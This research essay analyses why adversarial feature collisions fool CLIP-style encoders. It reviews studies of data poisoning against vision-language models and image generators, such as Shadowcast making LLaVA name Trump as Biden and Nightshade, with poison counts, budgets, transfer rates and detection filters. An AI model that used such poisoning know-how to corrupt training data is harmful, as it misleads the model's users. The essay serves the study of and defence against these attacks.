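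Real CLIP encoders seem to be this uneven. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) studied ImageBind, a Meta model that uses a large CLIP image encoder and turns 150,528 colour values into 1,024 numbers. Near a given picture, a few directions dominated the model's response. The paper's search for a matching embedding followed directions that moved the embedding about 100 times as far as random directions did, and about 10,000 times as far as directions that barely affect it.

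Researchers made changes that people could not see to every picture they tried, so that its embedding matched that of a chosen target. ImageBind then classified the altered pictures as the target. The similarity to the target's embedding rose roughly linearly along a straight line from an original picture to its altered version, which supports the linear argument of 2014 better than the idea of rare pockets.

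Salman and colleagues also matched embeddings in vision transformers trained without captions, including some that learn by filling in hidden patches. Their evidence is limited because they matched only a single summary vector, set no fixed cap on the change to each pixel, and presented examples instead of success rates at a stated budget.

### What contrastive training may add

CLIP's training on captions is a form of contrastive learning. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argued that another form, which compares altered copies of pictures without using labels or captions, makes encoders easier to fool. This form separates every picture from all the others, so it pushes apart even two photographs of dogs, a pair that Gupta and colleagues call a false negative.

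Over time, this pressure spreads the embeddings almost evenly over a sphere instead of gathering each class into a tight group. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between pictures of different classes was 1.19 times the distance within a class for an encoder trained this way, and 1.98 times for one trained with the same kind of loss plus labels. Loosely grouped classes have more pictures near their boundaries, where a small change can move them across.

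The difference in robustness was large when the perturbations were tiny. With changes of at most one brightness level, the ImageNet accuracy of a supervised vision transformer fell from 81.1% to 27.5%, while that of a contrastive one fell from 76.7% to 2.4%. The accuracy of DINO, an encoder that learns without labels but does not push pictures apart, fell from 78.0% to 14.1%. Gupta and colleagues also tested the cause more directly by leaving out pairs whose encodings were very similar. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 19.3%, about halfway to the 24.3% of the encoder trained with labels.

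At 8/255, the contrastive and supervised CIFAR-10 networks both fell to 0%. Contrastive training may therefore make very small attacks easier but make little practical difference at the budgets common for poisons.

The argument also explains label errors better than it explains collisions. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are nearly all at right angles to one another, and so are the centres of well-separated classes. A picture of a cat is therefore about as far from a picture of a deer whether the encoder spreads its embeddings evenly or groups them into well-separated classes. Spreading the embeddings moves the boundary closer to the cat without moving the deer closer.

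Contrastive training could also make collisions easier by magnifying small differences between images. An encoder has to do this to separate two photographs that look much alike, and it has no labels to show which fine details to ignore. Encoders trained on pictures alone learn to ignore whatever the random alterations to their training images change, such as colour or framing. OpenAI used only random crops when it trained CLIP, so CLIP had little direct training in ignoring such changes.

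Captions provide some guidance because they usually name what is in the picture, but they also create false negatives. If one caption in 10,000 describes a golden retriever, a batch of 32,768 contains about three, and the loss pushes each photograph away from the other two captions. The encoder can reduce that part of the loss by using any image detail that correlates with one caption's wording. Gupta and colleagues did not test CLIP, so it remains a conjecture that this makes its embeddings easier to match.

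*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) examined why CLIP's vision transformers cope worse with random noise than supervised ones. Replacing CLIP's weights with a supervised network's, block by block, did not fully remove the weakness. CLIP also has an extra normalisation layer near its input, but a transformer with that layer coped better with noise, so the layer is not the cause. The study did not identify which part of CLIP's training data or loss was responsible, and random noise is a much weaker test than a search for a collision.

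*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) measured which patterns in a picture most influence attacks on four CLIP encoders. Between 89% and 95% of the gradient's energy lay in medium and fine detail, with the highest figure for the encoder in LLaVA. These figures don't necessarily show a strong preference for fine detail, because there are many more fine patterns than coarse ones. If "low frequency" meant the lowest third in each direction, it would cover only 11% of all patterns, and a gradient spread evenly across them would have about 89% of its energy in medium and fine detail. But photographs vary mostly in their coarse patterns, so even an evenly spread gradient gives an attacker plenty of influence through detail that people hardly notice.

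### Replacing only the encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested how much of a vision-language model's weakness lies in its encoder. They fine-tuned CLIP to keep the embedding of any perturbed image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. This shrinks the numerator of R and leaves the denominator about the same. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else.

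With the original encoder, perturbations of at most 4/255 made LLaVA-1.5 produce the attacker's exact sentence in all 150 trials. With encoders trained to withstand 4/255, none succeeded. The attacks targeted output sentences instead of embeddings, but the result shows that the weakness is in the encoder. Reaching a chosen target is also much harder than causing any error. When one of the robust encoders classified pictures by comparing them with captions, untargeted attacks at 4/255 still cut its average accuracy from 61.1% to 32.4%. Robust training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, since the original encoder scored 73.1%.

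### Transfer from one encoder to another

A poison can transfer between encoders even if, as Zhu and colleagues noted, their embedding spaces differ. For example, rotating all of an encoder's embeddings leaves the distances between them unchanged. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that an attack that directly changes a model's internal representation transfers only if the two models' representations line up geometrically. A poisoner changes pixels instead, so transfer depends on whether the two encoders respond to the same patterns.

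By one recent measure, collisions rarely transfer between encoders. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images that are almost empty but have embeddings very similar to those of chosen targets. Of the images made for one CLIP encoder, 93.9% had their target as the closest match in that encoder. The figure was 1.1% in a second CLIP encoder that uses larger patches, and 0.6% in DINOv3, Meta's encoder trained without captions. For images made for the second CLIP encoder and tested on the first, it was 0.4%. The images contained no other object to compete with the target, so if they had contained patterns that CLIP encoders generally associate with it, the second encoder should have matched them to it more often.

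Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found much more transfer with a different kind of attack. They made a single perturbation of at most 12/255 that pushed many images' embeddings away from their original positions, and added it to every test image. They tested it on nine CLIP encoders that were not used to make it. Each encoder classified images by choosing the class whose caption embedding was closest to the image's embedding. The table gives the share of accuracy lost, averaged over the nine encoders.

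| Models used to make the perturbation | Eight datasets | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ImageNet classifiers | 38–51% | 24–31% |
| One CLIP encoder | 48% | 31% |
| Pool of 16 CLIP encoders | 69% | 56% |
| Pool of 32 CLIP encoders | 74% | 63% |
| Pool of 64 CLIP encoders | 76% | 63% |

The averages over eight datasets are high partly because CIFAR's images are small. With one source encoder, the loss was 73% on CIFAR-10 but only 19% on STL10, which has larger images of similar objects. Even so, none of the victim encoders was used to build the attack, so CLIP encoders must share some weaknesses.

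Perturbations from supervised classifiers did about as well as those from a single CLIP encoder, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division between training methods. However, the classifier attacks came from other research groups and used different objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The perturbations became easier for people to recognise with more source encoders. Many resembled buildings mixed with scraps of text. Those made with encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures looked like those pictures, so the patterns reflect the training data. Huang and colleagues noted that CLIP linked the building-like patterns to unrelated concepts such as cheese. A pattern can therefore come from the data and work across many encoders even if CLIP associates it with a different concept than a person would.

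They also aimed perturbations at ten chosen descriptions. With the pool of 64, the nine encoders gave the target description to 57% of ImageNet pictures, a high success rate for unfamiliar models. But in a search through 3,900 photographs for the target description, the altered picture ranked about 168th on average. The altered pictures were often closer to the target description than to the competing class names, but unaltered photographs were often closer still, so this looks more like a partial collision than a full one.

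The different aims probably explain most of the gap between these results and those for the nearly blank images. A perturbation that has to work on many pictures and many encoders can't rely on one encoder's peculiarities, while a search that only has to match one target in one encoder can use any direction that helps. A collision poison made with a single encoder can also use any such direction, although it starts from a complete photograph.

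*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, supports this explanation. It reports that perturbations made with one open vision-language model fooled GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, in 13% to 16% of cases. Using two source models raised the rate to 41%, and adding more raised it to no more than 45%. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that a single encoder contributes biases that do not transfer, while several encoders emphasize the directions they share.

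In a rough test of other encoders, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a success rate of 82% on a large CLIP model. The rate was 52% on EVA-CLIP (a CLIP variant), 45% on SigLIP (which also learns from captions but uses a different loss), and 39% on InternViT. The order is plausible, but the figures are preliminary and the encoders differ in size and data as well as training.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a less consistent pattern among detectors of AI-generated images. Attacks transferred between detectors based on CLIP and on Swin, a transformer that usually learns from labels, about 56% of the time. Attacks made with either of these worked on a detector based on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, only 8% to 10% of the time, but attacks made with DINOv2 worked on CLIP 31% of the time. This imbalance suggests that DINOv2 uses some of the same patterns as CLIP but depends on them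 less, because transfer should be about equally common in both directions if it depended only on which patterns two encoders share.

### Robust encoders share more

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) kept LLaVA-1.5's language model fixed and changed only the encoder. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks made with ordinary CLIP succeeded 35.0% of the time on CLIP itself and no more than 0.6% of the time on three robust versions. Attacks made with one robust version transferred better to another. The low transfer from CLIP is unsurprising, since the robust encoders had learned to resist small changes, but the transfer among them suggests that robust training leads encoders towards similar features.

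*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reached a similar conclusion by comparing learned representations. Adversarial training made the representations of contrastive and supervised networks more alike, so at least some of the difference between them lies in the brittle features that adversarial training removes.

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) tested whether a close match between embeddings means that the altered picture contains evidence of the target. Across six encoders (four robust ones, ordinary CLIP and SigLIP), the correlation between closeness of match and evidence of the target was only 0.03. Pictures made with the robust encoders scored between 3.3 and 5.0 for evidence of the target at the largest budget, while those made with SigLIP scored no more than 0.35 at any budget. Six encoders are too few to rule out a weak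 relation, and they differ in more than robustness. But the result agrees with the 2019 experiments, in which the target became visible only with robust networks.

A close match between the poison and the target in an ordinary CLIP encoder doesn't prove that the poison contains a pattern typical of the target.

### Comparing the predictions

The explanations in the earlier sections were mostly about classifiers. The table shows what each implies for CLIP-style encoders. Some of these predictions are inferences, because the original papers did not cover collisions.

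| Explanation | Ease of collision | Effect of scale | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension and linearity | Easy for pooled vectors, and easier at higher resolution | More data helps only if too little data is the cause | Good only where encoders weight pixels alike |
| Non-robust features | Small changes cover much of the distance, but the original's robust features keep the match incomplete | More data does not remove useful brittle features | Good between encoders with similar data, including supervised ones that use the same patterns |
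| Shortcuts of one training method | Varies with the method | No clear prediction | Good between CLIP encoders, poor from supervised ones |
| Bugs | Easy even at very small budgets | Better training should remove some | Poor even between CLIP encoders |
| Superposition | Easiest where many features share few dimensions | Wider layers help, while more concepts to store make it worse | Good where encoders arrange their features alike |

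The ease of matching pooled vectors doesn't favour any one explanation, since all of them allow it. The nearly linear paths that Salman and colleagues found support the arithmetic of the linear argument, but a linear response could equally come from learned non-robust features or from overlapping directions. Comparing pooled and patch embeddings at the same budget would be more informative, as would comparing the 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of CLIP's large encoder, because the linear argument predicts that the 336-pixel version is easier to attack. None of the studies above made either comparison.

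Huang and colleagues found that larger encoders trained on more data tended to be harder to fool. This fits both the idea that better training removes bugs and the theory that robustness needs more data. But the problem persists at scale, as one would expect if the brittle features are useful. Salman and colleagues matched embeddings in an encoder about twice the size of the one in LLaVA. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues found that robust fine-tuning also works on larger CLIP encoders.

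The encoders in these comparisons differ in size, training data and training method all at once. To test whether crowding from superposition causes collisions, researchers would need CLIP encoders trained on the same data with embeddings of different widths. If it does, the narrower encoders should be easier to attack, provided they learn the same concepts.

The transfer results rule out the simplest version of several explanations. One perturbation disrupted nine unfamiliar encoders, so collisions do not all exploit bugs. Supervised classifiers also worked as sources, so the shared patterns do not belong only to CLIP's training method. But the nearly blank images worked on only 1.1% of targets in a second CLIP encoder, so collisions do not consist mainly of features that all good encoders use. A collision search most likely finds a mixture of these, and matching a whole embedding in one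 encoder probably draws heavily on what is peculiar to that encoder. Superposition could explain part of what is peculiar, but these studies did not compare how the encoders arrange their features.

The most direct test would adapt the relabelling experiments of 2019 to captions. Researchers could make collisions with one CLIP encoder, give each picture the target's caption, and train a new encoder only on these pairs. If the new encoder could match ordinary photographs with their captions, the collisions must have contained patterns useful beyond the encoder that produced them. If it learned only from the visible content, the collisions were probably bugs or interference. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with encoders trained on pictures alone, but none of the CLIP studies described here did.

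## 2024 to 2026: what poisoned vision-language models show about the explanation

Poisoning a whole vision-language model tests the explanation less directly than relabelling collisions with the target's caption and training a new encoder on them. But unlike attacks on a finished model, it includes training on the colliding pictures. The main example is Shadowcast, an attack by Xu and colleagues that needs few poisoned samples.

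### Shadowcast as an experiment

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pictures with detailed descriptions, plus 5 to 200 poisons. They kept the CLIP encoder frozen and limited perturbations to 8/255. In two of the four tasks, they tried to make the model mislabel a picture, by calling a check-engine light a low-fuel light or identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden. In the other two, they tried to make it say that junk food is healthy or that playing video games is good for a child's physical health.

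With 30 poisons, both labelling attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. With about 50, the success rate was over 95% for Trump and 80% for the warning lights. An answer counted as a success only if it named the wrong concept and didn't mention the right one. The researchers tested each task on 200 photographs they hadn't used to make the poisons, and the attack also worked when they reworded the question. Scores on two general tests of visual question answering hardly changed. The video-game task is weaker evidence than the others, because a model trained only on clean data already called the games healthy for about half the test pictures.

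So a change of 8 levels can be enough on a widely used encoder, and the attacker can choose the concept. It is harder to tell from these results why the attack works, because most of them are consistent with all of the explanations.

### Why the cause hardly matters when the encoder is frozen

Write h for the part of the model after the encoder F, and t for the caption about A. Training on a poison *p* reduces the loss

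L(h(F(p)), t)

The pixels enter this formula only through F(p). If F(p) equals F(b), the loss and every weight update are the same as if the attacker had put the caption about A on an unaltered photograph of B. This holds whether the match came from a predictive pattern, overlapping directions or a fault in the encoder's weights.

Actual collisions are incomplete, but the effect need not be much weaker. Suppose h is a single weighted sum, the embeddings F(a) and F(b) have equal length and are at right angles, and the poison's embedding F(p) lies on the line between them, 88% of the way from F(a) to F(b). A training step that favours the answer "A" changes the weights in proportion to F(p), so it moves the answer for *b* 88% as far as a mislabelled photograph of B would.

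The same reasoning accounts for the errors on new photographs. Xu and colleagues paired their pictures at random, so the 50 poisons imitated many different photographs of check-engine lights. For the language model, this was much like training on 50 real photographs of check-engine lights described as low-fuel lights, so it is unsurprising that it generalised from them. Each F(b) already includes whatever the encoder's outputs for pictures of B have in common, so a close match to F(b) includes it too, even if the pixel change that produced the match is meaningless.

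*The Alignment Illusion* offers a check on this argument. Each of its reward models combined a frozen CLIP or BLIP encoder (BLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures) with a small scoring network trained on people's preferences. In one test, collisions with a budget of 8/255 shifted the reward towards the target concept slightly more than pictures that openly showed the concept did. Across six concepts and both reward models, poisoning 2% of the data raised the share of comparisons in which the models preferred the picture with the target concept from 8–56% to 88–100%.

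The distance between the poison's embedding and the target's fell steeply as the budget grew, then levelled off from about 8/255. If the original picture's robust features kept the embeddings from matching fully, a budget of 32/255 should have removed more of those features and brought the embeddings closer. However, the distance may already have been so small by 8/255 that a larger budget could hardly reduce it further.

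The reason a poison works matters more when the victim uses a different encoder or retrains the same one. A poison that relies on a quirk of one encoder should fail on another, and retraining defeated the attack that used a single poisoned frog image in *Poison Frogs*. Shadowcast can't test the effect of retraining, but Xu and colleagues did test other encoders.

### Poisons made with other encoders

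They made poisons with two other vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them. These poisons were less effective than those made with LLaVA's own encoder, but success rose steadily with the number of poisons in seven of the eight combinations of task and source model. The exception was the junk-food task with poisons from MiniGPT-v2. Poisons made with LLaVA-1.5 also worked on MiniGPT-v2, though less well than those made with MiniGPT-v2 itself.

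The captions alone might have caused this. A model trained on 100 descriptions of low-fuel lights could start to report low fuel for every dashboard, and this bias would also grow with the number of poisons. The junk-food exception is an unplanned control, because the captions did not depend on which model supplied the perturbations. If the captions were responsible, poisons from MiniGPT-v2 should have done as well on that task as the others. Jian and Yang later ran a proper control in a different kind of training, where three models trained on their chosen examples without the perturbations gave the attacker's answer at most 0.5% of the time.

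The perturbations therefore probably do carry over, even though the nearly blank images that matched their targets in one CLIP encoder hardly ever did so in another. A nearest-match test doesn't count partial movement towards the target, but such movement can add up during training. In the linear example, a poison that goes only 10% of the way towards B in the victim's encoder has a tenth of the effect of a mislabelled photograph, so 100 such poisons have the effect of ten mislabelled photographs. The true effect would be smaller, because a model that still recognises A in the picture has little to learn from a caption about A.

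Transfer suggests that Shadowcast's collisions partly use patterns that several encoders respond to, as Ilyas and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues did not test for non-robust features. They attributed their result to the known transferability of adversarial examples between vision models.

The perturbation could also transfer for reasons that don't require it to contain a pattern typical of check-engine lights. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 both use EVA encoders, which were trained partly to reproduce the features of a CLIP encoder and could have copied some of its quirks along with its useful patterns. All three encoders are also vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, so they may share weaknesses that come from that design. Or they may have learned similar features from similar pictures and arranged them so that the features interfere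 in similar ways.

A better test would use a victim model whose encoder had a different design, had no connection to CLIP and, ideally, was trained on different pictures. If the poisons still worked, predictive patterns in photographs would be the most likely reason.

### Cropping and compression

Shadowcast also still worked in all four tasks when the training pictures were randomly resized and cropped, even though the attackers had not prepared the poisons for these changes. In the classifier tests of *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, similar changes undid nearly all the attacks built to rely on bugs but few others. The comparison is reasonable because CLIP was also trained on random crops, which favors learning patterns that survive cropping.

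This supports shared patterns over bugs only weakly, because Xu and colleagues measured the success of a whole attack, whereas the classifier experiment followed individual pictures. Cropping could have ruined three quarters of 200 collisions and still left 50, which was enough for the labelling attacks. To settle this, someone would have to crop each poison and measure how close its embedding stays to the target's.

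When Xu and colleagues compressed every training picture as a JPEG, the attack still worked in three of the four tasks. Jian and Yang, using their own perturbations, found that with enough poisons their attacks on a politician's identity and on the colour of a traffic light withstood compression, but their attack on the colour of a car did not. An attack that fails under compression didn't necessarily use bugs, because compression also damages non-robust features, as the medical-image experiments showed.

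### Where collisions failed

In 2026, Jian and Yang tested collisions in preference training, where each example has a picture, a question and two answers, one marked as better. Each poison was a slightly altered picture with the correct answer marked as better. They attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model released in 2025. The table gives the share of unaltered test pictures for which the model gave the attacker's answer. Poisons made up 5% of the data in the car task and 2% in the other two.

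| Poison | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collisions | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Unaltered pictures with the preference reversed | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Jian and Yang's perturbations | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

Jian and Yang suggest that collisions did badly because the differences between answers in preference training are finer than those between a classifier's labels. The third row makes me doubt this is the main reason. If a photograph of Biden had exactly the embedding of a photograph of Trump, marking "Biden" as the better answer would be equivalent to showing the model a real photograph of Trump with the preference reversed. Reversed preferences worked very well, so preference training itself can't have been the obstacle. More likely, the collisions on this encoder were not close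 enough, or the model learned to use the remaining difference. I can't tell which, because the tables don't include embedding distances.

This is a reason not to assume that what worked on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, works on every later encoder. The newer models are still vulnerable to poisoned pictures (see the last row), but those perturbations steer the weight updates instead of imitating a photograph's embedding.

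Perturbations made with Qwen3-VL-2B also produced the attacker's answer 15% to 42% of the time on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, and 12.5% to 59% of the time on two models from another family, InternVL3.5. The larger Qwen model was not clearly the most vulnerable, as it should have been if transfer came mainly from belonging to the same family. This favours an explanation based on patterns shared across families. But these poisons are not feature collisions, so this is only indirect evidence about Shadowcast.

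### Collisions in image generators

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of collision against text-to-image models. In one example, a photograph of a dog has a caption about a dog but the features of a cat. An image generator learns which features go with a word, so the poisoned model draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. Shadowcast's errors appear instead on pictures of the imitated concept, because a vision-language model learns which words go with an embedding.

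About 100 poisons were usually enough. With 200, the success rate was 87% to 96% when the attacker and the victim used the same model, and 72% to 90% when they used different ones.

*Nightshade* also measures how clean pictures of a concept affect the poisoning of that concept, which the earlier studies of poisoned classifiers did not. The number of poisons needed rose in proportion to the number of clean training pictures related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of that number. This helps explain how a few dozen poisons can work in a very large dataset. It also supports the earlier guess that clean pictures of check-engine lights would weaken Shadowcast.

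The damage spread to related words. After 100 poisons aimed at one concept, such as "dog", the model produced wrong pictures for 76% of requests for the closest concepts, such as "puppy", but for only 5% of requests for distant ones. Shan and colleagues measured closeness between words, not pictures. The spread therefore comes mostly from how the generator relates words to one another and could occur whatever the perturbation contained.

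One result in *Nightshade* gives more direct evidence of what collisions contain. Shan and colleagues tried to filter out poisons with a model that, like CLIP, scores how well a caption fits its picture. The filter caught 89% of poisons that were plainly mismatched pictures and captions, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean pairs. It caught only 47% of the *Nightshade* poisons. An automatic captioning model also tended to describe the *Nightshade* poisons by what they visibly showed. Shan and colleagues concluded that the perturbations greatly change the features used by image generators but have little effect on those used by caption-matching models. They suggested that this is because image generators learn to reconstruct pictures, while caption-matching models learn to match them with text.

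This fits the view of Li, Wang and colleagues that brittle patterns are often useful under only one training method. But "little effect" may be too strong. The filter flagged 47% of the poisons, and would have flagged about 10% if it hadn't responded to them at all, so the perturbations may have weakened the match between picture and caption in many cases.

The result also limits what one can infer when a poison transfers between image generators, because their feature extractors can share a pattern that encoders in general do not use to recognise a cat.

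### What filters can reveal about the perturbation

If perturbations left a recognisable trace in the embedding, a filter could find the poisons and researchers could study the trace. So far, filters that look for unusual embeddings have had little success. In *The Alignment Illusion*, the best detector caught 23.8% of collisions while flagging 5% of clean examples. That detection rate may partly reflect the use of different image generators for the poisons and the clean pictures. Jian and Yang searched for isolated pictures in the embedding spaces of two CLIP encoders. Removing the most suspicious 5% of the data eliminated at most 4.9% of the poisons, no better than removing pictures at random.

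This is to be expected of collisions. A successful collision has an embedding much like that of a genuine photograph, so it should not stand out to a filter that uses the encoder the attacker fooled. This holds whether the collision relies on bugs or on predictive patterns.

Cleaning the pictures is another possible defence. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks based on pixel changes, including Shadowcast, are vulnerable to image purification, such as passing each picture through a network that compresses and rebuilds it. The paper groups Shadowcast with attacks that need a trigger in the picture, although Xu and colleagues' poisoned models make their mistakes on unaltered photographs. Purification may well remove many collisions, but, as with JPEG compression, removing them wouldn't identify their cause.

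*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for relationships across the whole dataset. It checks, for example, whether pictures with similar embeddings have similar captions, and whether the same phrase keeps recurring. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. The set-ups include attacks with triggers, so the average doesn't measure success against collisions alone. The filter also failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed examples from datasets that contained no poison.

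A filter of this kind could help identify the cause of a collision if researchers ran it with several encoders. If the poison works on the filter's encoder as it does on the victim's, the encoder would place a poisoned low-fuel picture among check-engine lights, where the caption doesn't fit; otherwise it would place the picture among other low-fuel lights, where the caption does fit. Repeating this with encoders that differ in design, training data and training method would show how widely each collision is shared, without the need to train a victim.
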